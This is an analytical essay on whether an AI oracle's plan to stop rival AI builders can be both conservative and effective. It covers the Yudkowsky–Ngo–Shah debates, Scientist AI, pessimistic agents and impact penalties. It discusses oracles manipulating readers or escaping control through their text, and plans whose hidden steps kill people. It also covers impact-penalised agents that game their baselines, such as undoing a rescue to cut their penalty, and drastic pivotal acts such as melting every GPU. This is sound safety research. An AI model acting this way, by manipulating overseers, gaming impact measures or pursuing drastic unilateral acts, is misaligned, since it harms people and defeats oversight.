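# Can an oracle's plan be cautious enough to trust and strong enough to stop rival AI builders?

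## The dilemma and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. The idea appeals to researchers who worry about AI agents, which act on their surroundings to pursue goals and can do harm directly if those goals are bad. A system that only writes answers apparently can't do harm this way.

Suppose a company has an oracle that reasons far better than its staff. Several other groups are months behind, and at least one of them will build an agent that it does not know how to control. The company's own restraint would not prevent that, so the operators ask the oracle how to stop the other groups.

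The oracle is asked to write a plan, meaning a sequence of actions that people or machines could carry out. Rival builders are any other companies, states or groups that could build a dangerous AI agent, whether or not they see themselves as competing. The plan has to amount to a pivotal act, one that prevents rival builders from causing a catastrophe with AI. Delaying one of them for a few months would not count, because another would soon follow.

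Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, explained the need for such an act in an online discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He guessed that even if much else goes well, there will be a period of three months to two years when only a very few groups have artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work people do). He argued that somebody has to use that period to keep everyone else from destroying the world. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI systems. He meant it to show how much power the task requires, not as a proposal. Ngo agreed to argue within this framing, though he complained that it "builds in doom by default".

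The operators seem to have only bad plans to choose from. A conservative plan, limited to steps that are familiar, low-impact or human-understandable, won't stop the rival AI builders. If the operators instead ask for whatever works, they will get a plan that nobody should carry out.

### Why an unexecuted plan can still be dangerous

Ngo raised the natural defence of oracles in that discussion. Suppose a system makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky replied with the case of a superintelligence that designs nanomachines as DNA sequences for a laboratory to turn into proteins. The laboratory makes the same proteins whether the system sends the sequences itself or a person retypes them from a screen into an email. Unless that person can tell from the sequences what they will build, retyping them delays the result without making it safer.

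Yudkowsky also worries that a very capable oracle would manipulate its readers. In "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on MIRI's site, he judges that producing text for humans to read is probably enough for a much smarter system to escape their control. The dilemma does not depend on this, because a plan can be dangerous even if the oracle has no wish to deceive anyone, or no wishes at all. If the oracle searches for plans and scores them by whether they stop the rivals, the winning plan can include a step that, when someone carries it out, stops the rivals and also kills a great many people.

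Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner, if anyone could build one, would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he argued that an operator could turn it back into the dangerous planner, without changing its internals, by giving it the real world as its "hypothetical". Nate Soares, who moderated, pointed out that a system that describes plans would still differ from one that executes them. Yudkowsky agreed but thought the difference was small, because the describing system is one line of code away from the executing one.

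He thought the danger came from the difficulty of the thinking. A one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" is a perfectly safe source of high-level plans. If an AI's high-level plan is better than that, he asked, what made it so hard to find that people had not already found and followed it? Whatever the answer, the AI has to work through a great deal of complicated reality to reach the plan, and during that work its search can go somewhere its operators did not intend.

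Two months later Rohin Shah sent both men a draft summary of the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*. The correspondence that followed contains the shortest version of the dilemma. Shah's draft attributed to Yudkowsky the view that a system which states plans without executing them might be an improvement, but not a big one. Yudkowsky answered that it is no significant improvement if the plans are supposed to be powerful enough to save the world when humans carry them out. If the plans are so weak that carrying them out has no inhumanly large consequences, the AI is "strategically isomorphic to a rock". Such an AI would be very safe, but it would do nothing to stop the rival builders. Yudkowsky had made the same joke to Ngo in September, when he offered to build a very safe rock for anyone who could save the world with one.

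The remark is a good test of proposals because it requires anyone making one to say what a safe oracle's plan would do to the rivals. It does not prove that nothing lies between a rock and a lethal plan, and Shah thought something might. He argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people executing it to realise where it leads. An agent acting alone does not have to meet this condition, so human execution raises the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes lethal. Shah found it "non-trivially probable" that an AI still below that level could help people carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky expects plans to become too complicated for their readers to understand well before they are strong enough to matter. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two points AI reaches first, and neither man had a measurement to settle it.

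Yudkowsky also had a theory that people miss the problem because they use one phrase for two different AIs. Suppose someone proposes an AI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they picture it handing over full recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology. When asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem. Shah disagreed that this described him. He also found stories of doom just as short on concrete detail, especially in the part where someone builds a superintelligence misaligned enough to cause extinction.

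### The argument in numbered premises

Neither discussion lays the reasoning out step by step, and any version that does will look tidier than what people believe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave that warning about the wider case for catastrophe in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which says that people came to expect ruin as many lines of evidence gradually shifted their opinion, not from a crisp deduction. Yudkowsky also asked Shah to stop calling the points he had made to Ngo his "main argument". Laid out step by step, the case against the oracle's plan runs as follows.

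1. Unless someone stops them, rival builders will build a dangerous agent.
2. No conservative plan can stop them. (This is the weakness claim.)
3. Any plan that can stop them relies on steps that people cannot evaluate.
4. Most plans of that kind are dangerous to carry out. (Together with premise 3, this gives the danger claim: any plan able to stop rival builders is unsafe to carry out.)
5. So no output of the oracle is both safe because restricted and strong enough to stop the rivals.

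In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky supports premise 1 by arguing that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five more groups will be able to. He argues that if all the powerful groups held back together, they would gain time but still face a deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Ngo and Shah both expected more from coordination than he did, and coordination could undermine either premise. If governments would shut down dangerous projects unprompted, premise 1 is false and the operators don't need to ask the oracle their question. If governments would do so only after being persuaded by a good, comprehensible plan, premise 1 survives but premise 2 is doubtful.

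For premise 2, the essay states flatly, "There are no pivotal weak uses." The reasoning is that the rivals do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the operators, so stopping them takes thinking that the operators could not have done themselves.

Premise 3 rests largely on one example. Yudkowsky asked Shah to imagine megabytes of instructions sent to tiny manipulators that put trillions of atoms in place, and said no human could possibly check what all those instructions were for. The example is persuasive about nanotechnology, but it is not enough to support a premise about every plan that would work, including legal, diplomatic and commercial ones.

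Premise 4 draws most on Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023). He uses "plan" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean action sequences that push the world toward some state that is hard to reach, so a shopping list would not qualify. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write, knowing only that it would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast-running whole-brain emulation (a working software copy of a human brain). He thinks pressing a button to execute that plan would very probably kill everyone. His reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency of plans for very different goals to share steps such as gaining resources and removing threats. People are both a resource and a threat. He writes that his claim holds for the vast majority of such plans, but not all.

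Those exceptions are why the argument needs premise 3. If the operators could evaluate the steps, they could discard the dangerous plans, even if most plans were dangerous, and keep asking until they got a safe one. They cannot use the safe minority because they cannot recognise it. "Unsafe" in the danger claim therefore has to mean unsafe given what the operators know, just as an unlabelled bottle from a poisoner's cupboard is unsafe to drink even if it holds water.

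Strictly, the conclusion follows from premise 2 alone. Premises 3 and 4 rule out lifting the restrictions and carrying out the strong plan anyway. The conclusion covers only plans that are safe *because they are restricted*. A plan might instead be safe because the system that made it had the right aims, and people might have good grounds to believe so. Yudkowsky does not call this impossible. He writes in the essay that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, one whose aims suit its makers, in six months. Operators who owned such a system would have no dilemma. The argument is about operators who have an oracle now, cannot yet vouch for it, and hope that restricting its plans will be enough.

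### Scientist AI

Some researchers would change the oracle itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, and they note its likeness to the oracles that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in 2012. It has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the available observations, and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X together with a candidate answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. Written out, this is the ordinary Bayesian average over theories T, given data D:

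P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Where the theories disagree, the answer comes out uncertain. The machine carries no memory from one query to the next.

Bengio and his co-authors argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it combines intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it keeps the intelligence but has no goals by design and can only report probabilities. Each query has exactly one correct probability under the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. They acknowledge that a real neural network only approximates this ideal, but they expect more computing power to bring it closer. They also suggest asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence, so that its forecasts cannot be self-fulfilling.

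Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for Scientist AI. It could help human scientists with research, serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm in an agent's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones, and help researchers build superintelligent systems more safely. None of these uses is planning against rival builders. They write that global coordination is the only solution game theory offers to the race between companies and between countries. They hope countries will agree more readily to regulate the most dangerous systems if they can get many of AI's benefits from a safe one. This approach relies on premise 1 being false, and it doesn't require a pivotal act.

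Nothing in the design would prevent the operators in the opening case from asking for a plan to stop their rivals anyway. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" describes how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened, and asking again. The operators' request would be the first step in that loop. Honest probabilities address the worry that an oracle manipulates its readers, but they don't make the steps of a plan less harmful. A system may accurately report that a plan has a 90 per cent chance of stopping every rival builder, but the operators would have to ask separately who else the plan would hurt. The paper proposes making that question routine by having a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of each answer and withhold any answer above a set threshold, so that it could filter plans. It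 says technical measures will probably not be enough and calls for legislation and international treaties as well.

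## Three ways a plan can be conservative

The weakness claim is that no conservative plan can stop rival builders. In this debate, "conservative" can refer to three different restrictions, and a plan can satisfy one while violating the other two.

- A plan is *familiar* if people would be fairly likely to write it, meaning that it is not too improbable under a reference distribution of human plans. In another version of the idea, a plan is familiar if it causes no kind of event that has never happened before.
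- A plan is *low-impact* if the world after someone carries it out differs little, on a stated measure, from a stated baseline.
- A plan is *human-understandable* if a stated group of readers, with a stated amount of time, can follow it. "Follow" can mean understanding each step, understanding why the steps together work, or foreseeing the consequences.

### Familiar plans

*Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on the former alignment research website Arbital, describes an AI that learns what a burrito is from examples and then has to make one. A conservative planner would cook it, while an unrestricted one might assemble it with nanotechnology. The reason to cook it, according to the Alignment Forum page *conservative concept*, is that a burrito made in the usual way seems less likely to be poisonous.

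To turn this into a rule, the operators could estimate how probable it is that a person would write a given plan, then limit how much more often the planner may pick that plan than people would. A quantilizer works this way. This is better than a simple cutoff on the probability, which would mostly ban long plans. If people choose each step of an ordinary plan with probability one in ten, given the steps before it, a five-step plan has probability 10⁻⁵ and a 20-step plan has probability 10⁻²⁰, though the longer plan is no stranger.

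A theorem supports the version about unprecedented events. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an idealised agent that earns a reward at each step and has a mentor, who may be human. The agent starts with a huge collection of models of the world and assigns each a probability, which it updates as it observes more. To choose an action, it takes models in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then evaluates each policy under whichever of those models is worst for that policy, and follows the policy with the best worst case. If β is 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95% pessimistic.

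An agent like this rarely tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step it estimates how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

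Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Take the true model of the world and alter it so that all reward stops forever once E occurs. Until E occurs, the altered model predicts everything exactly as well as the true one, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent picks something else, or leaves the choice to the mentor if every option scores zero. Writing w for the probability that the agent gave the altered model at the start, the result is:

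P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w

If w is 0.001, an agent with β = 0.99 gets no guarantee, because the right-hand side is negative. With β = 0.99999, the guarantee is 99 per cent. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it in advance, as long as a program could detect E within certain limits on time and memory.

But the theorem holds whether E is good or bad. No one has ever stopped every rival builder, so "every rival builder has stopped" is an unprecedented event too, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. A value of β could block human extinction and still permit the shutdown only if the agent started with a higher probability on the altered model for extinction than on the one for the shutdown, and those probabilities don't depend on which event people would prefer.

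The operators could also exempt the shutdown. Cohen and Hutter note that the proof works for any collection of models that includes the altered version for every event in some chosen set, so the operators could leave the shutdown out of that set. They would then have to specify exactly which shutdowns qualify, including whether one that kills the rivals' staff does. They would also need exemptions for unprecedented events along the way, such as the first closure of every large data centre in a country. The theorem was attractive because designers did not have to specify such things.

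The mentor may still cause E without violating the theorem. A human mentor who already knows how to stop the rivals can do so, but doesn't need the oracle.

A pessimistic agent doesn't just copy its mentor, however. In a toy example, the mentor flips a fair coin, where heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real given what they have seen, and hesitantly answer "very often". Such a planner might therefore give better advice than its mentor about things that have happened before. For now it is a mathematical ideal that nobody can compute except with very simple collections of models.

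### Low-impact plans

*low impact*, another explanatory page on alignment, describes an AI that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Someone who asks it to paint all cars pink can hope that it won't use self-replicating nanotechnology that keeps replicating after the last car is done. The usual way to build this in is to subtract a penalty from the score for the task:

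score = task value − λ × impact

The weight λ represents how much the operators care about impact compared with the task. The formula for impact is difficult to write because every action permanently changes the position of some atoms.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose measuring an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To give that second world some probability, they imagine sending the switch-on signal down a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. They would describe each world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their formulas defines impact as the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any such description. They hope that no AI could seize great power without disturbing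 some of these variables. Because the formula uses predicted probabilities, the AI isn't penalised for accidents it couldn't foresee, such as serving a breakfast that changes one voter's mood and tips a close election.

Other researchers measure impact by the options that an action destroys. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write R(x; s) for how easily an agent in state x can get to state s. R is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The impact of being in state x, when the baseline state is b, is the average loss of reachability over all N states:

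impact = (1/N) × Σ max( R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0 )

A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, because both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues tested the two measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, where the agent had to move a box to reach a goal. With the crude measure, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved.

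*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses a method called attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals rather than to reach states. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random. The penalty for an action adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of these goals, compared with doing nothing, and divides that sum by the agent's total ability to achieve them if it does nothing. In one set of gridworld tests, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

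Turner and colleagues penalise gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent that expected someone to switch it off could hide in the factory and become more able to achieve everything without being penalised. A group that has stopped all its competitors can achieve far more than before, so a planner that applied the same rule and measured impact from the group's position would penalise a plan to stop rival builders, even if nobody got hurt.

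### The choice of baseline

All these measures compare the plan's outcome with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether stopping the rivals counts as impact. Krakovna and colleagues test three baselines.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for any irreversible change, whoever causes it. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry human. Agents using this baseline with relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would be irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and treat it as a fault. But it is close to what the oracle's operators want, since a rival's dangerous agent would also be an irreversible change. The same penalty would also favour plans that prevent births and elections, because those are irreversible too.

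An inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never did anything, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere with the sushi. However, when Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They did this because the vase breaks in the baseline world, so breaking it reduces the penalty. A planner with this fault might stop the rivals, get credit for it, and then help them start again.

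Stepwise inaction, the baseline that did best in these tests, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues project what would follow from each option if the agent did nothing afterwards. This baseline avoided both faults when combined with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

They also describe a case where it fails. If an AI driving on a winding road stops acting at any moment, the car crashes. The AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

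If premise 1 is true, the operators are in a situation like the one in the car example. Suppose the rivals will kill everyone unless someone stops them. If the comparison mostly counts what is left after that catastrophe, a plan that stops the rivals but kills a million people destroys almost nothing that would have survived in the baseline. But if the comparison ends before the catastrophe, even a harmless way to stop the rivals looks like a huge disturbance to a world where nothing had gone wrong.

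One could also compare the plan with what people would do unaided. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The proposal's baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For the oracle, the equivalent baseline is whatever the operators would do without its advice. If premise 1 holds, the rivals then build their agent, so this baseline has the same problem.

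### A worked example

Suppose task value is the percentage chance that every rival stops, and that the operators have somehow agreed on a measure of impact. They compare a careful plan, in which governments close the rivals' data centres, with a reckless plan that adds a regional blackout. The blackout would shut down a few hidden data centres but also cut power to hospitals. The numbers are invented.

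| Plan | Task value | Impact | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 90 | 60 | 30 | −60 |
| Reckless | 98 | 64 | 34 | −62 |

The blackout adds 8 points of value and 4 of impact, so the careful plan beats the reckless one only if λ is above 2. But the careful plan has 90 points of value and 60 of impact, so it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 1.5. The planner therefore never chooses the careful plan, whatever the value of λ. If the operators start with a high λ and lower it slowly, the planner proposes nothing until λ reaches about 1.53, and then proposes the reckless plan, with the blackout.

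Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this jump. They imagine operators who lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, then lower it once more and skip the safe range, landing in the dangerous one. They add that there may be no safe range, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI.

Turner and colleagues ran into a small version of the problem in their gridworlds. Reaching the goal earned 1 point but also ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its extra goals. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal was therefore 1, so the agent scored 1 − λ for reaching it. At the default setting of λ = 0.67 that was 0.33 points, but with λ above 1 the agent never went to the goal. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises a model for rule violations on the way to a task, reports that training with the penalty and no reward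 for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

This result depends on the invented numbers, though. If the blackout added 10 points of impact instead of 4, any λ between 0.8 and 1.5 would select the careful plan. A penalty works when the harmful extra gains less per point of impact than the plan as a whole. Krakovna and colleagues' examples fit this condition. Walking around a vase takes an agent only a little more time, so a modest penalty is enough to save the vase, and an omelette is valuable enough to justify breaking the eggs. Stopping every rival is harder because the intended effect is enormous, and a terrible side effect may add only a little to it.

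A harmful plan can have a lower impact than a less harmful one. Secretly killing a thousand engineers might disturb fewer of Armstrong and Levinstein's variables than a treaty that reorganises the chip industry. If both plans were equally likely to stop the rivals, the killings would then score better at every positive value of λ.

### Exempting the intended effect

The natural fix is to stop penalising the planner for the effect that the operators asked for. In the example, that removes 60 points of impact from both plans. The careful plan then scores 90 whatever λ is, and the reckless plan scores 98 − 4λ, so the careful plan scores higher whenever λ is above 2. This works only if someone can tell the planner which 60 points to ignore.

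Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to do this. The easiest is to exempt whatever message the AI sends and penalise all its other effects. They point out that the message can still be very dangerous. An oracle's message is its plan, so the exemption removes nearly all the protection.

They also suggest exempting success. Suppose people want stock tips, and will announce in a year that the advice was good if they have multiplied their money by ten. The AI then has to keep the world close to one in which it was off, they followed a random tip, and they got just as rich by luck. It makes that result more likely, but leaves the rest of the world as it would have been if they had been lucky. Armstrong and Levinstein want the lucky result to be reasonably possible without the AI. For example, if the AI's job is to pick the best of a thousand stocks, a random choice has a one-in-a-thousand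 chance of matching it.

Applied to the rivals, this method would compare the plan with worlds where every rival stopped without the AI's help, whether because of a treaty or because a nuclear war or pandemic ended chip production. If a treaty was very unlikely, the disasters may make up most of the comparison, and a plan that starts a nuclear war would then count as low-impact. If a treaty was fairly likely, the comparison is a good one, but people then had a fair chance of stopping the rivals without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein say that an AI of this kind gives the best version of advice that a human or a random selector could have given, which is close to asking for a familiar plan.

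Their most ingenious suggestion splits the job between two AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its output only by what would happen if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still count as low-impact. In reality both are on and the laser hits. This would fail if the AIs could observe each other, which may not be a problem for two oracles that only write. The bigger obstacle is that the operators don't yet know what kind of plan would stop the rivals, so they cannot divide it into halves that are harmless separately. With the asteroid, people already knew what to do and lacked only two numbers.

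A good exemption may still be possible. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls the approach promising in the medium term, but reports that researchers have trouble even defining low impact. One worry in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* is that low-impact agents may be much harder to get useful work out of. That worry seems justified for a plan to stop rival builders.

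### Human-understandable plans

There are three things a reader might understand about a plan, and they can come separately.

Understanding each step is the easiest of the three. A chess beginner who copies a computer's moves knows how each piece moves but couldn't explain why the moves win.

Understanding why the whole plan works means knowing how its steps lead to the goal, but that leaves out effects that play no part in reaching it. Engineers who put CFCs in refrigerators knew every step of the process and why the gases cooled food. Nobody realised for more than forty years that the same gases would damage the ozone layer.

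A workable standard would require the plan's readers to foresee every consequence serious enough to make them reject it. The operators would like to foresee all the consequences, but no plan of any size meets that stricter standard.

People sometimes trust a procedure without knowing why it works. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about the mechanism. Doctors trust them because so many patients have woken up afterwards. An untried plan has no such record, so the operators have to rely on what they can predict by reading it.

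Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor watching over an agent may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the sequence is so complex that the mentor would never stumble into it. Having a human review each plan therefore gives less protection than having a planner that suggests only what a human would have done.

### How the restrictions come apart

An order to start a war is familiar, because governments have given many of them, and soldiers understand it, but its impact is enormous. A computer's proof of an obscure theorem may use ideas that no mathematician would have tried, yet change nothing outside a few journals. If the proof runs to a million lines, no person can follow it.

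The weakness claim is easier to defend under some of these meanings than others. If "conservative" means causing no unprecedented event, the claim is almost true by definition, since a world in which every rival has stopped would be unprecedented. The claim is nearly as easy to defend if "conservative" means low-impact with no exemption for the goal, at least when impact is measured against a world in which the rivals carry on. If "conservative" means that people can understand the plan, or only that each step is familiar, the claim needs evidence about what such plans can achieve.

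That last restriction is much looser than it sounds. Arbital describes conservative plans as ones that resemble previously approved plans, whereas *conservative concept* also allows plans that resemble the *elements* of approved plans. Suppose the operators approve 1,000 familiar actions, such as sending an email, signing a contract or ordering a chemical, and let the oracle combine any 20 of them in any order, with repeats. This allows 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences. A reviewer who had read a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have read about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the sequences are nonsense, but a rule about single steps doesn't exclude any dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's example of the laboratory that makes proteins from an emailed sequence also consists of familiar steps.

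Familiar steps can also lead to something new and very good. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox was gone, the first time people had eradicated a human disease. Health workers eradicated it by vaccinating people and tracing cases, as they had done many times before. A planner limited to familiar steps could have proposed that campaign, but one that refused to cause any unprecedented event would have had to leave the last cases alone.

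## The argument that conservative plans are too weak

The final campaign against smallpox took about ten years. Anyone trying to stop rival AI builders would probably have less time, and their opponents, unlike the virus, could read their plans. The argument that conservative plans are too weak comes mainly from Yudkowsky's MIRI essay "AGI Ruin".

### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky starts from premise 1. A group that builds a weak AI and goes no further does not stop others from building a stronger one. He calls the resulting trade-off "safe-but-useless", and in this essay he illustrates it with a sponge instead of the safe rock. People keep suggesting to him that AI should do only some job that seems safe. Sometimes he answers that the job takes powerful thinking and isn't safe after all. More often he answers that doing the job would not keep Facebook AI Research, a Meta laboratory, from destroying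 the world six months later.

He calls the sponge passively safe because it is too weak to do harm. He compares an AI that could perform a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers' precautions keep working.

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky calls his usual example, burning all the world's GPUs, a "mild overestimate" of what it would take to keep somebody else from destroying the world in six months or three years. He writes that if nothing less would work, burning them would be the correct answer and he could no longer deny advocating it. So he thinks something less drastic would work, but he doesn't name it, and he expects every pivotal act he knows of to stay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people are prepared to discuss.

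His example of a plan that is too weak is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. That would be "cool", he writes, but it would not stop anyone. A treaty that closed the world's largest data centres would be far stronger than the tweets and far less drastic than the nanomachines. His examples don't show whether such a treaty would be enough.

A weak pivotal use would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be weak enough to be passively safe. What people do with it must be strong enough to keep any other AI from destroying the world a year later. It must also be something people cannot already do without AI. Yudkowsky writes that nothing meets all three, that there is no reason why anything should, and that people have looked. He was a little more careful the year before, when he told Ngo that "so far as I can tell" there is no act of this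 kind that humans could do alone.

### If a familiar plan would work, why has nobody carried it out?

The condition about what people can already do rests on an inference. People know how to carry out familiar steps, so if a plan made of familiar steps would stop rival builders, people could carry it out today without an AI. Nobody has done so, so there is probably no such plan.

In early 1917 someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that convoys wouldn't work against submarines. Navies had protected merchant ships by sailing them in escorted groups since the age of sail. German submarines were sinking about one in four of the ocean-going ships that left Britain, yet the Admiralty was not using convoys to protect them. It thought it had far too few escorts, partly because its published figures showed 2,500 ships arriving in British ports every week. That number included small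 coastal vessels, and an officer who checked found that only about 140 of the weekly arrivals were ocean-going ships. Britain introduced convoys that spring, and submarines sank fewer than one in a hundred of the ships that sailed in the ocean convoys.

The plan was familiar, and any sailor could understand it. It also worked against a capable opponent who did not want to be stopped, the feature of the AI case that Yudkowsky stresses. The Admiralty had the means to carry it out years earlier but lacked a correct number. So people can fail to find, or fail to believe in, a plan they could easily carry out.

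Governments can also know of a plan and not want to carry it out. They know how to cut the power to a data centre, and doing that to every large one would at least slow rival AI builders a great deal. They haven't done it because it would be enormously expensive and most officials don't think the danger justifies the cost. The fact that nobody has carried out this plan is therefore poor evidence that it would fail.

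The inference is much stronger against weak AIs than against conservative plans. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky concludes that no AI able to stop every other AI is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness". If an AI has no abilities that people lack, it is fair to ask why people don't do the job themselves. But the oracle in the opening case reasons far better than its operators, so it might find a plan that they could follow but would never have thought of. To support premise 2, his argument needs the further assumption that people would already have found any familiar plan that works, and the convoys are a counterexample to that as a general rule.

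### Yudkowsky and Shah on modest help

Yudkowsky put the "do it now" test to Rohin Shah when they talked in November 2021. He had asked Shah how a safely narrow AI could possibly help with alignment research. Shah suggested that an AI assistant could inspect another neural network, run experiments on it, and label its parts with phrases or pictures that people understand. It could also rewrite the network as readable computer code, or search for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad. Researchers could then train the network on those inputs or use them as a test. Shah also mentioned faster literature reviews and paper-writing, but doubted that Yudkowsky was asking about those.

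Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews were enough to save the world, people should be spending at least $50 million on them right away. If nobody could spend that much on them effectively, he said, then nobody could build the dataset needed to train a narrow AI to do them either. He added that he often answers proposals for weak uses of AI by suggesting that people start on them now, using humans. Shah didn't think spending $50 million on good assistants would be crazy, but he agreed that this was not the main thing to think about.

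This reply is convincing for literature reviews, because people can already do them and more money would buy more of them. It is less convincing for labelling the parts of a network, where the obstacle is the amount of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has ten million parts worth naming and each takes a researcher an hour. At $50 an hour, $50 million pays for a million hours, which is a tenth of the job. People already know how to do this work, but they could not finish it before the rivals caught up.

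Yudkowsky thought that "AIs helping us with alignment" could mean three very different things. One is an AI smart enough to give people the textbook from the future, which he considered powerful enough to matter, but lethal. Another is an AI that helps with literature reviews, which would be safe but change nothing. Between these are clever training methods that translate parts of a network's "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers into ordinary language. He said people had always planned to try these methods, and he did not expect them to prevent ruin.

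Shah said he meant the training methods. He agreed that separating the three ideas was useful, but noted that it had not revealed what he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about. Yudkowsky objected that a better view inside AI systems would give researchers stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill them, but no way to make the systems stop. He had plenty of his own ideas for getting that view, and guessed that about three would work if somebody tested 60. Shah thought researchers could also use what they found to change the system, for example by training it on the inputs that had made it misbehave.

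None of Shah's examples would directly stop a rival builder. They would make AI safer for whoever used them. If rivals used them too, the operators would benefit without stopping anyone, because each rival would be less likely to cause a disaster.

### What an oracle could add to familiar steps

An oracle might find a combination of familiar steps that nobody has tried. People have considered only a tiny share of the many possible sequences, but that doesn't show that any of the untried ones would stop the rivals. Even if one would, the oracle has to recognise it, which means predicting how companies and governments will behave for months after the first step. The plan also has to keep working once the rivals notice it. They can hire lawyers or move abroad, and if they are only a few months behind, they may soon have their own oracle to ask for a response. Making these predictions may take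 the powerful thinking that Yudkowsky considers dangerous, even if people could carry out every step by telephone.

An oracle's speed is another possible advantage. Yudkowsky grants in the MIRI essay that human science could overcome every difficulty he lists if it had 100 years and unlimited retries. An oracle that thinks a thousand times as fast as a research team could do a century of the team's thinking in about five weeks. But that wouldn't give anyone the retries, because in his view people who make a bad enough mistake with a powerful AI don't get to try again.

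Speeding up the thinking also doesn't shorten the rest of a project. Suppose a project would take people 20 years, 15 of them spent thinking and five spent waiting for experiments, construction and elections. If the oracle cut the 15 years to five and a half days, the project would still take five years. Yudkowsky expects the leading groups to have at most two. The oracle's speed can therefore make a conservative plan fast enough only if nearly all of the delay comes from thinking and the operators can read and use the results as fast as the oracle produces them.

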